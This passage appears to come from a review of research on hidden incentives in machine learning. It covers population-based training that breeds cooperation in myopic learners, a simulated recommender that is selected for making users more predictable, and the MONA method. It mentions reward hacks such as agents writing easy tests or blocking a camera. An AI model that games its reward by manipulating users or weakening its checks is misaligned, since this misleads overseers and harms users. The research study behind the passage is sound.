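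They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings. Each learner still had γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier moves, so it scores higher than one that has been defecting. Population-based training therefore copies cooperators, even though each learner's own updates push it towards defection.

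Shorter intervals between comparisons made cooperation more common, because the outer loop had more chances to select. Cooperation appeared even with a single round between comparisons, where the outer loop can't reward a longer stretch of play. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its present reward. To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised the total reward over each interval. The policy-gradient learner produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

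Correlation between an agent's successive moves can produce cooperation without any outer loop. A Q-learner with γ = 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1 cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If its previous moves were split equally between cooperation and defection, it would estimate an average payoff of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0, and defects after defecting, which pays −1/2. Similarly biased estimates let two memoryless Q-learners cooperate at γ = 0.

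To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The next learner in that copy then benefits from an act of cooperation, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that cooperated. This reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, though it remained as high as 20% with ten learners and an interval of one round.

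The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where recommendations changed both what users liked and which users stayed. The researchers scored recommenders on how accurately they predicted clicks. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. The outer loop could favour recommenders that made their users more predictable, although the designer had asked only for good predictions. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the results show that an outer loop can amplify them, but not how strong they are in real services.

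Later research has deliberately used outer loops to reward long-term influence. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained DUOS on payoffs over a whole lifetime. Meta-gradient learning could have a similar effect, because its reference discount factor γ′ can be high even when the agent starts at γ = 0. Xu and colleagues note that the reference return could extend over many episodes.

MONA's results don't rule out the problem that Krueger and colleagues found. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings that worked for both training methods and didn't tune them for a particular score. A firm that trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total training reward would favour any agent that had happened to write easy tests or block the camera. To keep the benefit of a short horizon, the firm would have to select agents by a measure that these hacks can't raise, such as the separate tests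 in the programming experiment.
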